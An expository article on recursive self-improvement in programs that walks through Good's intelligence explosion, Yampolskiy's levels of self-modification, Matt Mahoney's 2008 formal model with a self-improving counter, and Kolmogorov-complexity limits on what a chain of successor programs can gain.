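# Recursive self-improvement in programs: Mahoney's model and why self-modifying systems are hard to analyse

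## What it means for a program to improve itself

In recursive self-improvement, a system produces a better version of itself, which then does the same. In the simplest case, a computer program writes a successor that does the same job better and then writes the next one. People have argued about the possibility since the early days of computing, mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, devised a mathematical model of the process and proved some of its limits within that model.

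The classic statement of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations of him often leave out that condition. He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would be built within the twentieth century.

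Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. By definition, a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity is better than they are at designing machines, but the definition doesn't determine how much better its successor will be. If each machine designs one that surpasses it by half the previous margin, the gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on continue forever, but their total never exceeds 2. For an explosion, more intelligence has to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis.

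In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. He added that such a program needs some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. The mathematician John von Neumann had argued in the late 1940s that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while each machine above it can build one more complex than itself.

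Good's own version describes feedback in technological development, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and the loop may run through human researchers, AI systems, automated tests and computer hardware together. It does not need any program to rewrite its own code. A program that does so is a special case, and the one people can reason about most exactly, because what changes is a definite piece of code.

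### Changing, improving, and improving at improving

Many programs change their own code without getting better at anything. Yampolskiy calls this self-modification and puts it on the lowest of three levels. His example is a computer virus that disguises itself. Antivirus software looks for known sequences of code, so each time the virus spreads, it reorders its instructions or adds ones that have no effect. This makes each copy look different without changing the harm it does.

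At the next level, which Yampolskiy calls self-improvement, the program gets better by a method that doesn't change. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and breeds the next generation by mixing and mutating the best. The candidates improve, but the rules for scoring and breeding them stay the same. Another example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which started from random moves and was given only the rules of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of playing against itself. Its learning algorithm stayed the same throughout, a point that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make in *Hyperagents* about this whole line of self-play programs.

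The top level is recursive self-improvement, where the system also "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy observes in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* that the levels nest, since every recursive improver is an improver and every improver modifies itself.

A program can run on its own code without reaching the top level. Yampolskiy imagines an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs and makes them run faster, being applied to itself. In his illustration, which uses hypothetical figures, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The compiler now applies its optimisations faster, but it has no way to come up with new ones. The Alignment Forum, an online forum for research on AI safety, makes a similar distinction about human history in its entry on recursive self-improvement. People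 have improved their situation enormously by passing on knowledge and tools, but the entry does not count that progress as recursive because they still have the brains they had fifty thousand years ago.

In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working program on the top level. Researchers have since built some that at least have the right structure. A hyperagent, as Zhang and colleagues define it, is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the program, including the rewriting part itself. Both parts call a frozen language model, so the program changes only its scaffold, the ordinary code that prompts the model, gives it tools and handles its output. In their experiments, the rewriting part acquired a persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions, and it used both to produce later ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*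 (2026) proposes that a system is recursive if a change it keeps alters how it produces the next improvement, and these hyperagents meet that test.

It does not pass Yampolskiy's stricter test, which also requires the improvements to grow more substantial over time instead of running into diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

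An experiment with another system shows that a program can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that revises a language model's training data, scaffold and internal parameters, as well as its own policy for choosing among such changes. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a comparison in which the revised policy and the original one continued from the same starting system with the same budget. The revised policy added 7.2 points in the next round and the original added 4.9. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The system had therefore become a better improver, at least in this setting and not counting the resources used to revise the policy, which the budget left out. But the gain per round shrank with both policies. A similar comparison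 for a system named AIDE² ended in a tie, at about 0.780 against 0.782 after three runs on each side.

It seems wiser to leave the pace of improvement out of the definition. A chain of programs in which each better version continues the process is recursive even if the improvement slows down, and whether it does slow down should be investigated separately.

After many rounds of self-improvement, almost none of a program's original code may survive. Yampolskiy suggests that such a program is in effect trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Whether a new version is better depends on the measure. A sorting program that produces the same output in half the time has plainly improved, but a general-purpose assistant that has become better at chemistry and worse at law may or may not have. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, define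 improvement relative to an evaluator, which may be a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. They surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed evaluator outside the system. Far fewer people have worked on systems that may also rewrite the evaluator, where improvement is much harder to define.

### Programs as data, and what no program can decide

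Exact claims about such chains rely on a few ideas from the theory of computation, most of them from the 1930s to the 1960s.

A program is a piece of text, and computers store text as bits, zeros and ones. The Python program `print(7)`, which prints the number 7, has eight characters of eight bits each, 64 bits in all. A second program can read, copy or alter those bits like any other data. If it changes the seventh character from 00110111 to 00111000, it has written a new program, `print(8)`. A string of bits can also stand for a whole number, so theorists often treat programs as numbers, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) does.

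In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For example, the table might have three rules: on a 0, write 1 and move right; on a 1, write 0 and move right; on a blank cell, stop. This machine turns 0110 into 1001, and it can only flip bits. Turing showed that there is also a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape, together with an input, and then does whatever that machine would have done. The software that runs Python programs is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite. A self-improving program therefore needs no new hardware for its successor, and it can run a proposed successor as a trial before handing over to it.

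Two programs can give the same answers but differ greatly in running time, the number of steps a program takes before it stops. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million names, one program might start at the top and make up to a million comparisons. Another might look in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20. For some tasks, the number of steps grows very quickly with the size of the task. Trying every string of n bits takes 2ⁿ trials, so each additional bit doubles the work. At a billion trials a second, trying every string as long as `print(7)`, which is 64 bits, would take nearly 600 years.

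The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. It measures how much information x contains, regardless of how long x takes to produce. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because `print("0"*1000000)`, which is only 18 characters or 144 bits long, produces it. If you toss a coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the resulting sequence almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences. Fewer than one such sequence in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

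Complexity in this sense does not measure quality or how random something looks. The million coin tosses are useless, yet they contain more information than many useful programs. The first million digits of pi look random but have low complexity, because a short program generates them.

Some programs never stop, and it can be hard to know which. For example, a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Anyone with a general method for telling whether programs stop could settle the conjecture without doing any number theory. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops, because however long it has run, it may still stop later.

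The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can do this for all programs. Suppose that a program H could. A program D could then take the code of any program p and use H to check whether p stops when given its own code as input. D is written to run forever if p would stop, and to stop if p would run forever. When given its own code, D would therefore stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. The halting problem also prevents any program from computing the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) for every x. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces x, one would have to know which shorter programs never stop.

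Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result about stopping to a program's behaviour in general, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can decide in every case whether a program outputs 7 when the input is 0. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 1,000 characters, which is easy to check.

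Moser and colleagues connect the theorem to self-improvement. If the current program is fixed and a program's score depends only on its behaviour, then scoring higher than the current program is also a property of behaviour. As long as some program has this property, no checker can always finish and always correctly decide whether a given program has it. The theorem does not rule out checkers that are right about many programs, that sometimes return no verdict, or that measure performance only within a time limit.

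We can now split Good's argument into three questions. The first is what a chain of successors can gain. A program that writes out its successor is already a description of that successor, which limits how much new information the chain can gain in Kolmogorov's sense, but not how much speed. The second is who can tell that a successor is better. Rice's theorem limits how far a program can meet Minsky's requirement, and a program that cannot recognise its improvements has no reliable way to keep them. The third is how fast the process could go, given that someone or something has to find each improvement, test it and pay for the computing time. Good expected an explosion. The gains in Tan and colleagues' system shrank instead, though five rounds of one system are weak evidence.

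## Mahoney's model, step by step

In *Is there a model for RSI?* (June 2008), Mahoney asked the subscribers of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, whether anyone knew of a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). He meant a simulated world whose inhabitants make themselves more intelligent, or better by some other suitable measure. He also asked why anyone should believe that people are about to achieve RSI in reality if nobody could build even a simulation of it.

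Mahoney required that the agents receive no outside information about how to improve and that no outside judge choose among them. Genetic algorithms therefore don't qualify, because the agents don't choose the fitness function that selects among them. He put this more strongly five days later, writing that the parent has "sole authority to make fitness decisions for its children". He also objected to models in which a designer handicaps an agent and then lets it remove the handicap. Such an agent never surpasses the original, unhandicapped version, and he would not call the process RSI unless the agent could tell for itself that the handicap was gone.

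Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. In favour, he noted that people improve themselves through school, practice and reading, though he doubted that this counts. Computers seemed likely to match the brain's computing power within a few decades, and after that more intelligence might only take a hardware upgrade. People might also understand their own design, since by his figures a human brain can learn about 10⁹ bits while the genes behind it hold only about 10⁷. The design would therefore fit in a person's memory, but that doesn't mean the person could understand it.

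He argued against RSI, saying that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for Kolmogorov complexity), that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and that he knew of no model that did not involve evolution. He also argued that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent one "would already be that smart". This last argument does not hold for improvements in speed, because a slow program can write a faster one and confirm the gain by counting steps without becoming faster itself.

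By September Mahoney had put the question to two more mailing lists, and as far as he knew the answer was still no. If RSI is possible, he thought, people have to make the first self-improving AI friendly and keep its goal stable through every revision, which he considered very hard. If it is impossible, he expected intelligence to develop by evolution alone, with no hope of making it friendly. In the same message he dismissed another subscriber's proposal to measure an agent by its output relative to the resources it uses, because a one-line program that prints "paperclip" forever would score very well.

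On 14 September 2008 Mahoney announced his own attempt, "a (rather trivial) recursively self improving program", and the draft of a paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*. The announcement survives in a reply by Denis, another SL4 subscriber, in *A model of RSI* (2008). Mahoney soon accepted Denis's objection.

### The definitions

Yampolskiy restates the draft's definitions in his paper on seed AI and again in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. The definitions begin with the goal function G, which assigns a real-number score to every natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), with higher scores being better. Every output stands for a natural number, so G can score any output. For example, *Artificial Superintelligence* (Reddy, 2020), a preprint that repeats some of Mahoney's definitions, describes a program whose goal is to find large prime numbers. One suitable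 G for this program gives n the score n if n is prime and 0 otherwise.

The next part of the model is P(t), the result of running a program P on input t for t steps on a universal machine. If P has halted by then, P(t) is the positive number that its output encodes; otherwise, P(t) is 0. The program therefore receives its time limit as input. Given t = 1,000, for example, the prime-finder has 1,000 steps to find and print the largest prime it can. The halting problem doesn't prevent us from computing P(t), because we only need to check whether P halts within t steps.

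A program has goal G at time t if two conditions hold:

- for some t′ > t, G(P(t′)) > G(P(t));
- for every t′ > t, G(P(t′)) ≥ G(P(t)).

This means that more time will eventually raise the score and will never lower it. Yampolskiy adds that if P has goal G, its score keeps growing without a maximum once t exceeds some constant C. The natural reading is that P has goal G, with no time specified, if it has goal G at every t greater than some C.

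This is an odd use of the word "goal", because the definition concerns only the program's outputs. The program need not represent G or aim at anything. A program that does its job perfectly has no goal in this sense, since its score cannot rise. In June Mahoney had worried that programs competing at chess would eventually solve the game and have nothing left to improve. His definition excludes such goals.

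The definition of "Q improves on P" needs some reconstruction. Both of Yampolskiy's papers have lost the symbols for "there is" and "for every" at this point, and the second half of the definition, as printed, denies what the first half asserts. Presumably the inequality there should run the other way. The missing symbol in the first half can hardly be "for every t" either, because on the input 0 no program has time to do anything and they all get the same score. A reading that stays close to the printed text is that Q improves on P with respect to G if

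- P and Q both have goal G;
- for some t, G(Q(t)) > G(P(t));
- there is no t such that G(P(t′)) > G(Q(t′)) for every t′ > t.

So Q is ahead at least once, and P never takes the lead for good. This reconstruction is rather weak. If P scores 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6 and Q scores 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, with both patterns continuing, they swap the lead forever, so each counts as an improvement on the other. A stricter version would require Q to be ahead on every input from some point on. Mahoney may have intended something in between, but the example below satisfies both versions.

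An improving sequence with respect to G is an infinite list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each program improves on the one before. Nothing so far says where the programs come from. Mahoney therefore allowed one more input, −1, on which a program prints another program. P₁ is a recursively self-improving program with respect to G if

Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i > 0,

and the resulting list is an improving sequence.

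A limit of −1 steps makes no sense, so a program must be allowed to run for any length of time when it writes its successor. The definition treats a second and a billion years alike. The model therefore does not count the steps spent searching for a better program, although in practice this search takes the most computation. Reddy combines Mahoney's definitions with a different model that does count them.

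The input −1 is the same every time, so it carries no information, and P₁ alone determines the whole chain. This meets Mahoney's requirement that nothing come in from outside. It also let him prove that the n-th program holds only about log n more bits of information than P₁.

### A counter that qualifies

Let G(n) = n, so that bigger numbers are better, and consider this program:

*Set i = 1. On an input t of 0 or more, print t + i. On the input −1, print this whole text with the value of i raised by one.*

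Version 1 of the program adds 1 to its input, version 2 adds 2, and so on. Such a program is possible because a program can print its own text. McCabe records in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008) that Peter de Blanc had described a similar machine on SL4 that June, which copies itself and raises a model number in each copy. De Blanc used it to dispute Mahoney's claim that a machine cannot output one more complex than itself.

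The time limit makes the results irregular for small inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that version i takes 37 steps, plus one for each binary digit of i and four for each binary digit of t. On an input with six binary digits (32 to 63), version 1 needs 37 + 1 + 24 = 62 steps, and on one with seven (64 to 127) it needs 66. Version 2 needs one more step in each case, because 2 has two binary digits. Up to t = 61, neither version finishes in time and both score 0. From t = 62, the results are as follows.

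| Input t | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | 63 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| Version 2 | 0 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 70 |

Version 1 finishes just in time on 62 and 63 but fails on 64 and 65, because those inputs are one digit longer. It succeeds on every input from 66 onwards because the time limit grows with t, while the work grows only with the number of digits in t.

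Version 1 has goal G with C = 63. The condition for having the goal fails at t = 62, where version 1 scores 63 but drops to 0 two inputs later, and it also fails at t = 63. For every later t, the score never falls below its value at t and eventually rises above it. The definition uses the constant C to ignore early inputs, because otherwise a program could fail to have a goal just because its score happened to drop on a few small numbers.

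Version 2 improves on version 1. It is behind at inputs 62 and 66 but ahead at 63 and from 67 onwards, which also satisfies the stricter reading. The same holds for every later pair, because the later version prints a number larger by one once both finish in time. Extra digits in the counter delay this point very little. On these figures, version 1,000,000 finishes in time on every input from 85 upwards. Each version prints the next when given −1, so the list is an improving sequence and version 1 is a recursively self-improving program.

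Nobody would call this program intelligent, and its endless improvement achieves little even by its own goal, because a fixed program that prints t × t eventually overtakes every version in the chain. For example, the fixed program beats version 1,000,000 from t = 1,001 onwards, if it finishes the multiplication in time.

The size of each improvement doesn't matter to the definition either, because the definition only compares scores. Replacing G(n) = n with G(n) = 1 − 1/(n + 1) keeps all outputs in the same order, but the score never reaches 1. Every version still improves on the last. At t = 100, however, the step from version 1 to version 2 adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point, and all the later steps together add less than a hundredth. A program can therefore satisfy Mahoney's definition while its gains dwindle as they do in the halving example against Good's argument, so satisfying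 the definition is not enough to show that an explosion will follow.

Replacing the silly goal with a harder one doesn't help. If the goal is again to print a large prime, version i can count the binary digits of t, add i, and print the prime at that place in the list of all primes. A million has 20 binary digits, so on t = 1,000,000 version 1 prints the 21st prime, 73, and version 2 prints the 22nd, 79. Both could have printed far larger primes in a million steps. Each version improves on the previous one only because the designer made the previous one worse than it had to be. Mahoney had objected to this kind of handicapped agent in June.

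These programs also never evaluate themselves or their successors. The counter doesn't compute G or compare itself with its successor, and it would print the same successor if G rewarded small numbers. In June Mahoney had wanted the parent to decide which of its children are fitter. The definition requires the programs in the list to improve, but it doesn't require any of them to check that they do.

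### Code and data

Denis raised a different objection the day after Mahoney's announcement, calling the idea of a program "rewriting itself" an illusion. A program on a Turing machine is stored on the tape with everything else. As it runs, it can write on empty cells or over the cells that hold its own text. Overwriting C cells of that text only gives it C more cells of working memory, which hardly matters when the tape is infinite.

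Denis's example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short program solves it by breaking the job into smaller ones. To move three discs from A to C, it moves two from A to B, moves the largest from A to C, then moves the two from B to C. It breaks up the two-disc jobs in the same way. While the program runs, the computer keeps a list of unfinished jobs, and "move three discs" is soon replaced by a longer list of smaller moves. Someone who watched only that list would see instructions that keep rewriting themselves. Denis said such a person is "watching the wrong program", because the actual program is a few lines long and never changes.

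The same argument applies to any chain that fits Mahoney's definition. A fixed program can store the text of version 1 as data, run that text on the input −1, and replace it with the result. It repeats this until it has used half of its time, then runs the latest version on t. In the counter example, if each replacement takes 50 steps, an input of 10,000 leaves time for 100 replacements, so the program reaches version 101 and prints 10,101. On an input of 20,000, it reaches version 201 and prints 20,201. The fixed program's own text never changes. Judged by its inputs and outputs, it is just a program that does better with more time, which is what Mahoney meant by a program with a goal.

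Mahoney agreed the next day. He wrote to Denis that code and data cannot be told apart, and that under his own definitions RSI is no different from "a simple program with a goal".

The objection is sound, but a program can still gain from a better successor. Denis showed that this gain doesn't depend on rewriting the program's code. Switching from a name-by-name search of an alphabetical list to the halving method saves the same work whether the new method is stored in the program's code or in its data. The choice can still affect running time, since a program that interprets stored instructions usually runs more slowly than one that carries them out directly, but this doesn't change the definition.

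People who build AI systems run into the same problem. In *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one contributor pointed out that AI programs in languages such as Lisp and Prolog often keep their goals and some of their algorithms in data structures. It is unclear whether such a program would need to rewrite any code to improve itself. The same question applies to the hyperagents of 2026, because a useful lesson could go into either their scaffold or their memory. It would be strange to call the system self-improving in only one of these cases.

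### What should count

After giving up his definition, Mahoney asked how RSI could be defined meaningfully, starting from examples. He was inclined to count as RSI accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate and use knowledge better, books on how to write books, software that helps people write software, computers that help people design faster computers, and genetic engineering of people for larger brains. He would not count machine learning, human education, evolution, the development of language and culture, or economic development.

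Mahoney suggested that RSI, unlike the cases he rejected, uses no outside information that was unavailable at the start. Those who carry out the improvement must know the goal and how to compute it, and must be able to test themselves or their offspring for progress. In the rejected cases, the goals of the parts differ from the goal of the whole. A teacher's goals differ from a student's. Evolution favours competitive fitness, while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. People in an economy try to make money, but together they produce a complex organisation that can support a large population.

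The examples don't fit the rule very well. An engineer who designs a faster computer learns from prototypes and measurements, and genetic engineers could hardly enlarge the human brain without years of experiments, so both use much information that was unavailable at the start. Machine learning presents the opposite difficulty, because although most of it learns from outside data, AlphaZero's self-play comes close to meeting the rule. Reddy gives a chess program that learns by self-play as an example of self-improvement. Mahoney's lists seem to follow an intuition about which processes are aimed at their own improvement, and a ban on outside information doesn't quite capture it.

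Adding the missing test to the definition would not help much, because a self-test is only as demanding as the goal it uses. Suppose that each version must compute G for itself and for its proposed successor on some inputs, and print the successor only if the successor scores higher. The counter can easily compute t + i and t + i + 1, check that the second number is larger, and carry on as before.

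Mahoney ended by asking how his idea could be "expressed formally as a property of Turing machines". Denis answered in October with a proposal that focuses on resources instead of outputs. It starts with a general problem-solver that finds the shortest program that fits the problem, finds a program that computes the same thing within the time and memory available, and runs that second program. Self-improvement then means finding a way to carry out these steps with less time or memory. This excludes the counter, because printing a larger number saves neither. But no program can carry out the first step in general, since that would require computing Kolmogorov complexity. Denis recognised this and called the scheme beautiful but unfeasible. On this view, the solution is to give up full generality and use knowledge about the problems that actually occur, which Denis believed to be far fewer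 than the mathematically possible ones.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model with a similar structure to Mahoney's. It builds an endless sequence of programs S₀, S₁, S₂, …, each better than the last by a given utility function, which corresponds to Mahoney's G. The paper conjectures that, within its model, a system can keep modifying itself in this way only if S₀ has a specific architecture for inspecting itself. Mahoney's definition has no such condition because it deals only with what programs print.

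Recursive self-improvement still has no agreed definition. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), METR, a research group that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reports that everyone uses the term for feedback from what AI models can do to the improvement of the models. Some people use it for any such feedback, and others only for feedback that is strong enough. The counter doesn't meet even the looser definition. Version 1,000,000 prints larger numbers than version 1, but it is no better at making its successor, which it still does by adding one.

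## How much information a chain of successors can gain

In Mahoney's model nothing comes in from outside, so everything in the n-th program of a chain must follow from the first. This limits the information it can hold, and the proof takes only a few lines. Consider the following program:

*Take the text of version 1. Run it on the input −1 and replace it with what it prints. Do this n − 1 times, then print the text.*

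This prints version n, or Pₙ. To write the program down, one needs version 1, the number n and the loop itself. The shortest program for Pₙ cannot be longer than this one, so

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c,

where c is the length of the loop. In an ordinary programming language the loop takes a few hundred bits, whatever n is.

Describing the number n takes few bits, since it has only about log₂ n binary digits. The description must also show where the number ends, so we put the count of digits in front, writing each binary digit of that count twice and then adding 01 as a stop mark. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which has ten digits. Ten is 1010 in binary, which becomes 11001100 when each digit is written twice. Adding the stop mark and the ten digits of 1,000 gives a description of 20 bits. In general, K(n) is at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, plus a small constant.

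| Number of versions | Binary digits of n | Bits that mark the length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 10⁹ | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 266 | 20 | 286 |

The last row is for a chain with roughly one version for every atom in the observable universe, and its 286 bits would fit in 36 characters of text. For any chain that anyone could run, the loop's code takes more bits than the version number.

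Yampolskiy reports Mahoney's proof and gives the result as O(log n). The complexity of the n-th version grows no faster than a constant multiple of log n, where the constant includes the complexity of version 1.

Bounding the information gained at each step separately gives a much weaker limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, which means that running a program f on x adds at most the information in f, plus a constant. If each new version could add 200 bits, a million versions could add 200 million. The bound above is much tighter because every step is the same, so a description of one step and the number of steps are enough to describe them all. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) makes the same point about a string of n ones, which a program of about log n bits can print.

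### Can a program write one more complex than itself?

Mahoney's claim that a Turing machine cannot output a more complex one is false as stated, though people still repeat it. De Blanc's counterexample is a machine that raises a model number each time it copies itself.

The copies form an endless line of different machines. Only finitely many machines can be as simple as machine 1 or simpler, because only finitely many programs are that short. The line must therefore eventually reach a machine more complex than machine 1. Call the first such machine N. Machine N − 1 is no more complex than machine 1, so it outputs a machine more complex than itself. Thomas McCabe, another SL4 subscriber, agreed and pointed to the theorem behind the slogan, which includes a small constant that the slogan leaves out. A program can output a more complex program, but the constant limits how much more complex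 it can be.

The same counting shows that some growth is unavoidable if all the versions differ. There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so among 2ᵐ different versions at least one must have a complexity of m bits or more. A million is more than 2¹⁹, so at least one of a million different versions has 19 bits or more, and over 700,000 of them have at least 18. The highest complexity in the chain must therefore grow at least as fast as log n in the long run.

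If version 1 has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the counting argument guarantees only that a more complex successor appears somewhere among the first 2¹⁰⁰¹ versions, so it may take a very long time. The argument also requires all versions to differ. Under the looser reading of Mahoney's definition, a chain could alternate forever between two programs that keep overtaking each other, and never gain anything. The stricter reading rules this out.

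Complexity doesn't rise steadily either. In the counter from Mahoney's model, version 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far simpler than most of the versions just before it, because `2**1000` is a short way to write its number. Its score is still higher than theirs on every input large enough for all of them to finish.

### Complexity is not ability

Yampolskiy concludes from the O(log n) result that an RSI program could gain very little knowledge in practice. That conclusion also assumes that a program must contain more information to do better. The counter is an exception because, once both versions finish in time, version 1,000,000 scores 999,999 points more than version 1 but needs only a few dozen more bits.

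The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the premise in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, given unlimited memory and time. Life evolves there, builds computers and spreads between galaxies, and its scientists study mathematics for trillions of years. The simulated universe and everything in it contain only 400 bits of information, because the program produces all of it. A single human brain contains far more, since 400 bits are not nearly enough to specify one particular brain. Yet we would expect the civilisation to be better at mathematics than the brain.

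Yudkowsky also considers a more technical argument, which starts from a theorem about the halting problem. Any program that correctly decides halting for every program of up to N bits must itself have a complexity of about N bits or more. This complexity is necessary but not sufficient, so taking in more information does not by itself let a program decide more cases. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits", for example, raises complexity without helping at all. Yudkowsky writes that he would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states (internal settings) could decide halting for all machines with up to 50. He concedes that a mind without any input could not improve its mathematics beyond the level of such a simulated civilisation, but a practical project would be unlikely to reach that limit.

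The argument came back years later on Twitter, where a user named Anton defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world. He argued that a better predictor must be more complex because it captures more of the world's complexity. He concluded that no program can write a better predictor than itself, since no program can output one more complex than itself. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a good predictor can be short. An ideal reasoner follows a simple rule, and describing a flawed one takes additional information to specify its errors.

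A reader of the post gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the starting position, the starting velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola. If each number takes 32 bits and each point needs a time and a height, the first program stores 6,400 bits and the second stores only 96. The second program predicts better, and the first could have written it by fitting a parabola to its own data.

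Other readers thought Anton meant only programs that are already the shortest possible for their accuracy. In that case, a more accurate program must be at least as long. But even this version of the argument does not produce a contradiction, because a program that people write is very unlikely to be that short, and de Blanc's correction still applies.

### Time, copies and outside information

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program that writes out every possible text in order of length and prints those that are valid proofs from the usual axioms of mathematics is short, because it needs little more than the axioms and a proof checker. Its output includes a proof of every theorem that follows from those axioms. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem it prints also has low complexity, because a short program can produce that proof by running the list until a proof of the theorem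 appears.

At a billion texts a second, the program would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years to get through all the texts of 25 characters (200 bits), and the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to more than a hundred pages. A successor that finds the same proof in a week may contain no additional information, but a mathematician could get the proof from the successor and, in practice, could not get it from the original program.

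AlphaZero raises the same problem. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are short, and specifying a trained copy takes little more than adding the number of games it has played against itself. A copy that has played a trillion games therefore has nearly the same complexity as one that has played a single game, although only the first plays well. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computing time. Among the programs that run within the time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from the data. The remaining bits count as random.

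Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any such rule. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned the little there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because the output was effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing time and learned a good deal of structure.

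So computation alone can produce something worth learning, and nearly identical rules differ greatly in how much they produce. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure and does not guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task. A closed chain can gain epiplexity while its Kolmogorov complexity barely changes, but it still has to find computations that are worth running.

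The bound also doesn't account for the number of copies. McCabe thought a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of that of one PC, but they could still be much more useful. A billion exact copies of a program take only about 42 bits more to describe than one copy, plus a constant, because one can describe a single copy and say how many there are.

McCabe added that the issue is moot, because any device in the real world receives input of enormous complexity. For practical systems he is right. If the versions in a chain also read a file, the bound increases by the amount of information in the file. A one-megabyte file can add up to eight million bits, compared with 32 bits for a million rounds of self-rewriting. But Mahoney excluded outside information on purpose, and the exclusion matters a great deal for some questions. Although a closed chain can work out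 a theorem given enough time, it cannot work out a stranger's telephone number, however intelligent its members become, because nothing in version 1 determines the number.

### Would the builder already be as smart?

In June 2008 Mahoney also argued that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent one "would already be that smart". This argument is about ability rather than information. Yampolskiy turns it into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R₁ cannot solve a problem X but rewrites itself into a version R₂ that can. The rewriting could count as part of R₁'s method for solving X. Then R₁ could solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption.

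The word "cannot" changes meaning during the argument. If it means "cannot ever, even by rewriting itself", the argument is valid, but its assumption already rules out self-improvement. There is no contradiction if "cannot" means "cannot within a given time". Suppose R₁ runs on a computer that takes a billion steps a second, and needs 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years, to solve X directly. It can write R₂ in 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes, and R₂ solves X in a thousandth of a second. Given unlimited time, both programs solve X. Within one second, R₂ can solve X but R₁ can't, even if it starts rewriting itself. Within a day, R₁ can solve X only by writing R₂.

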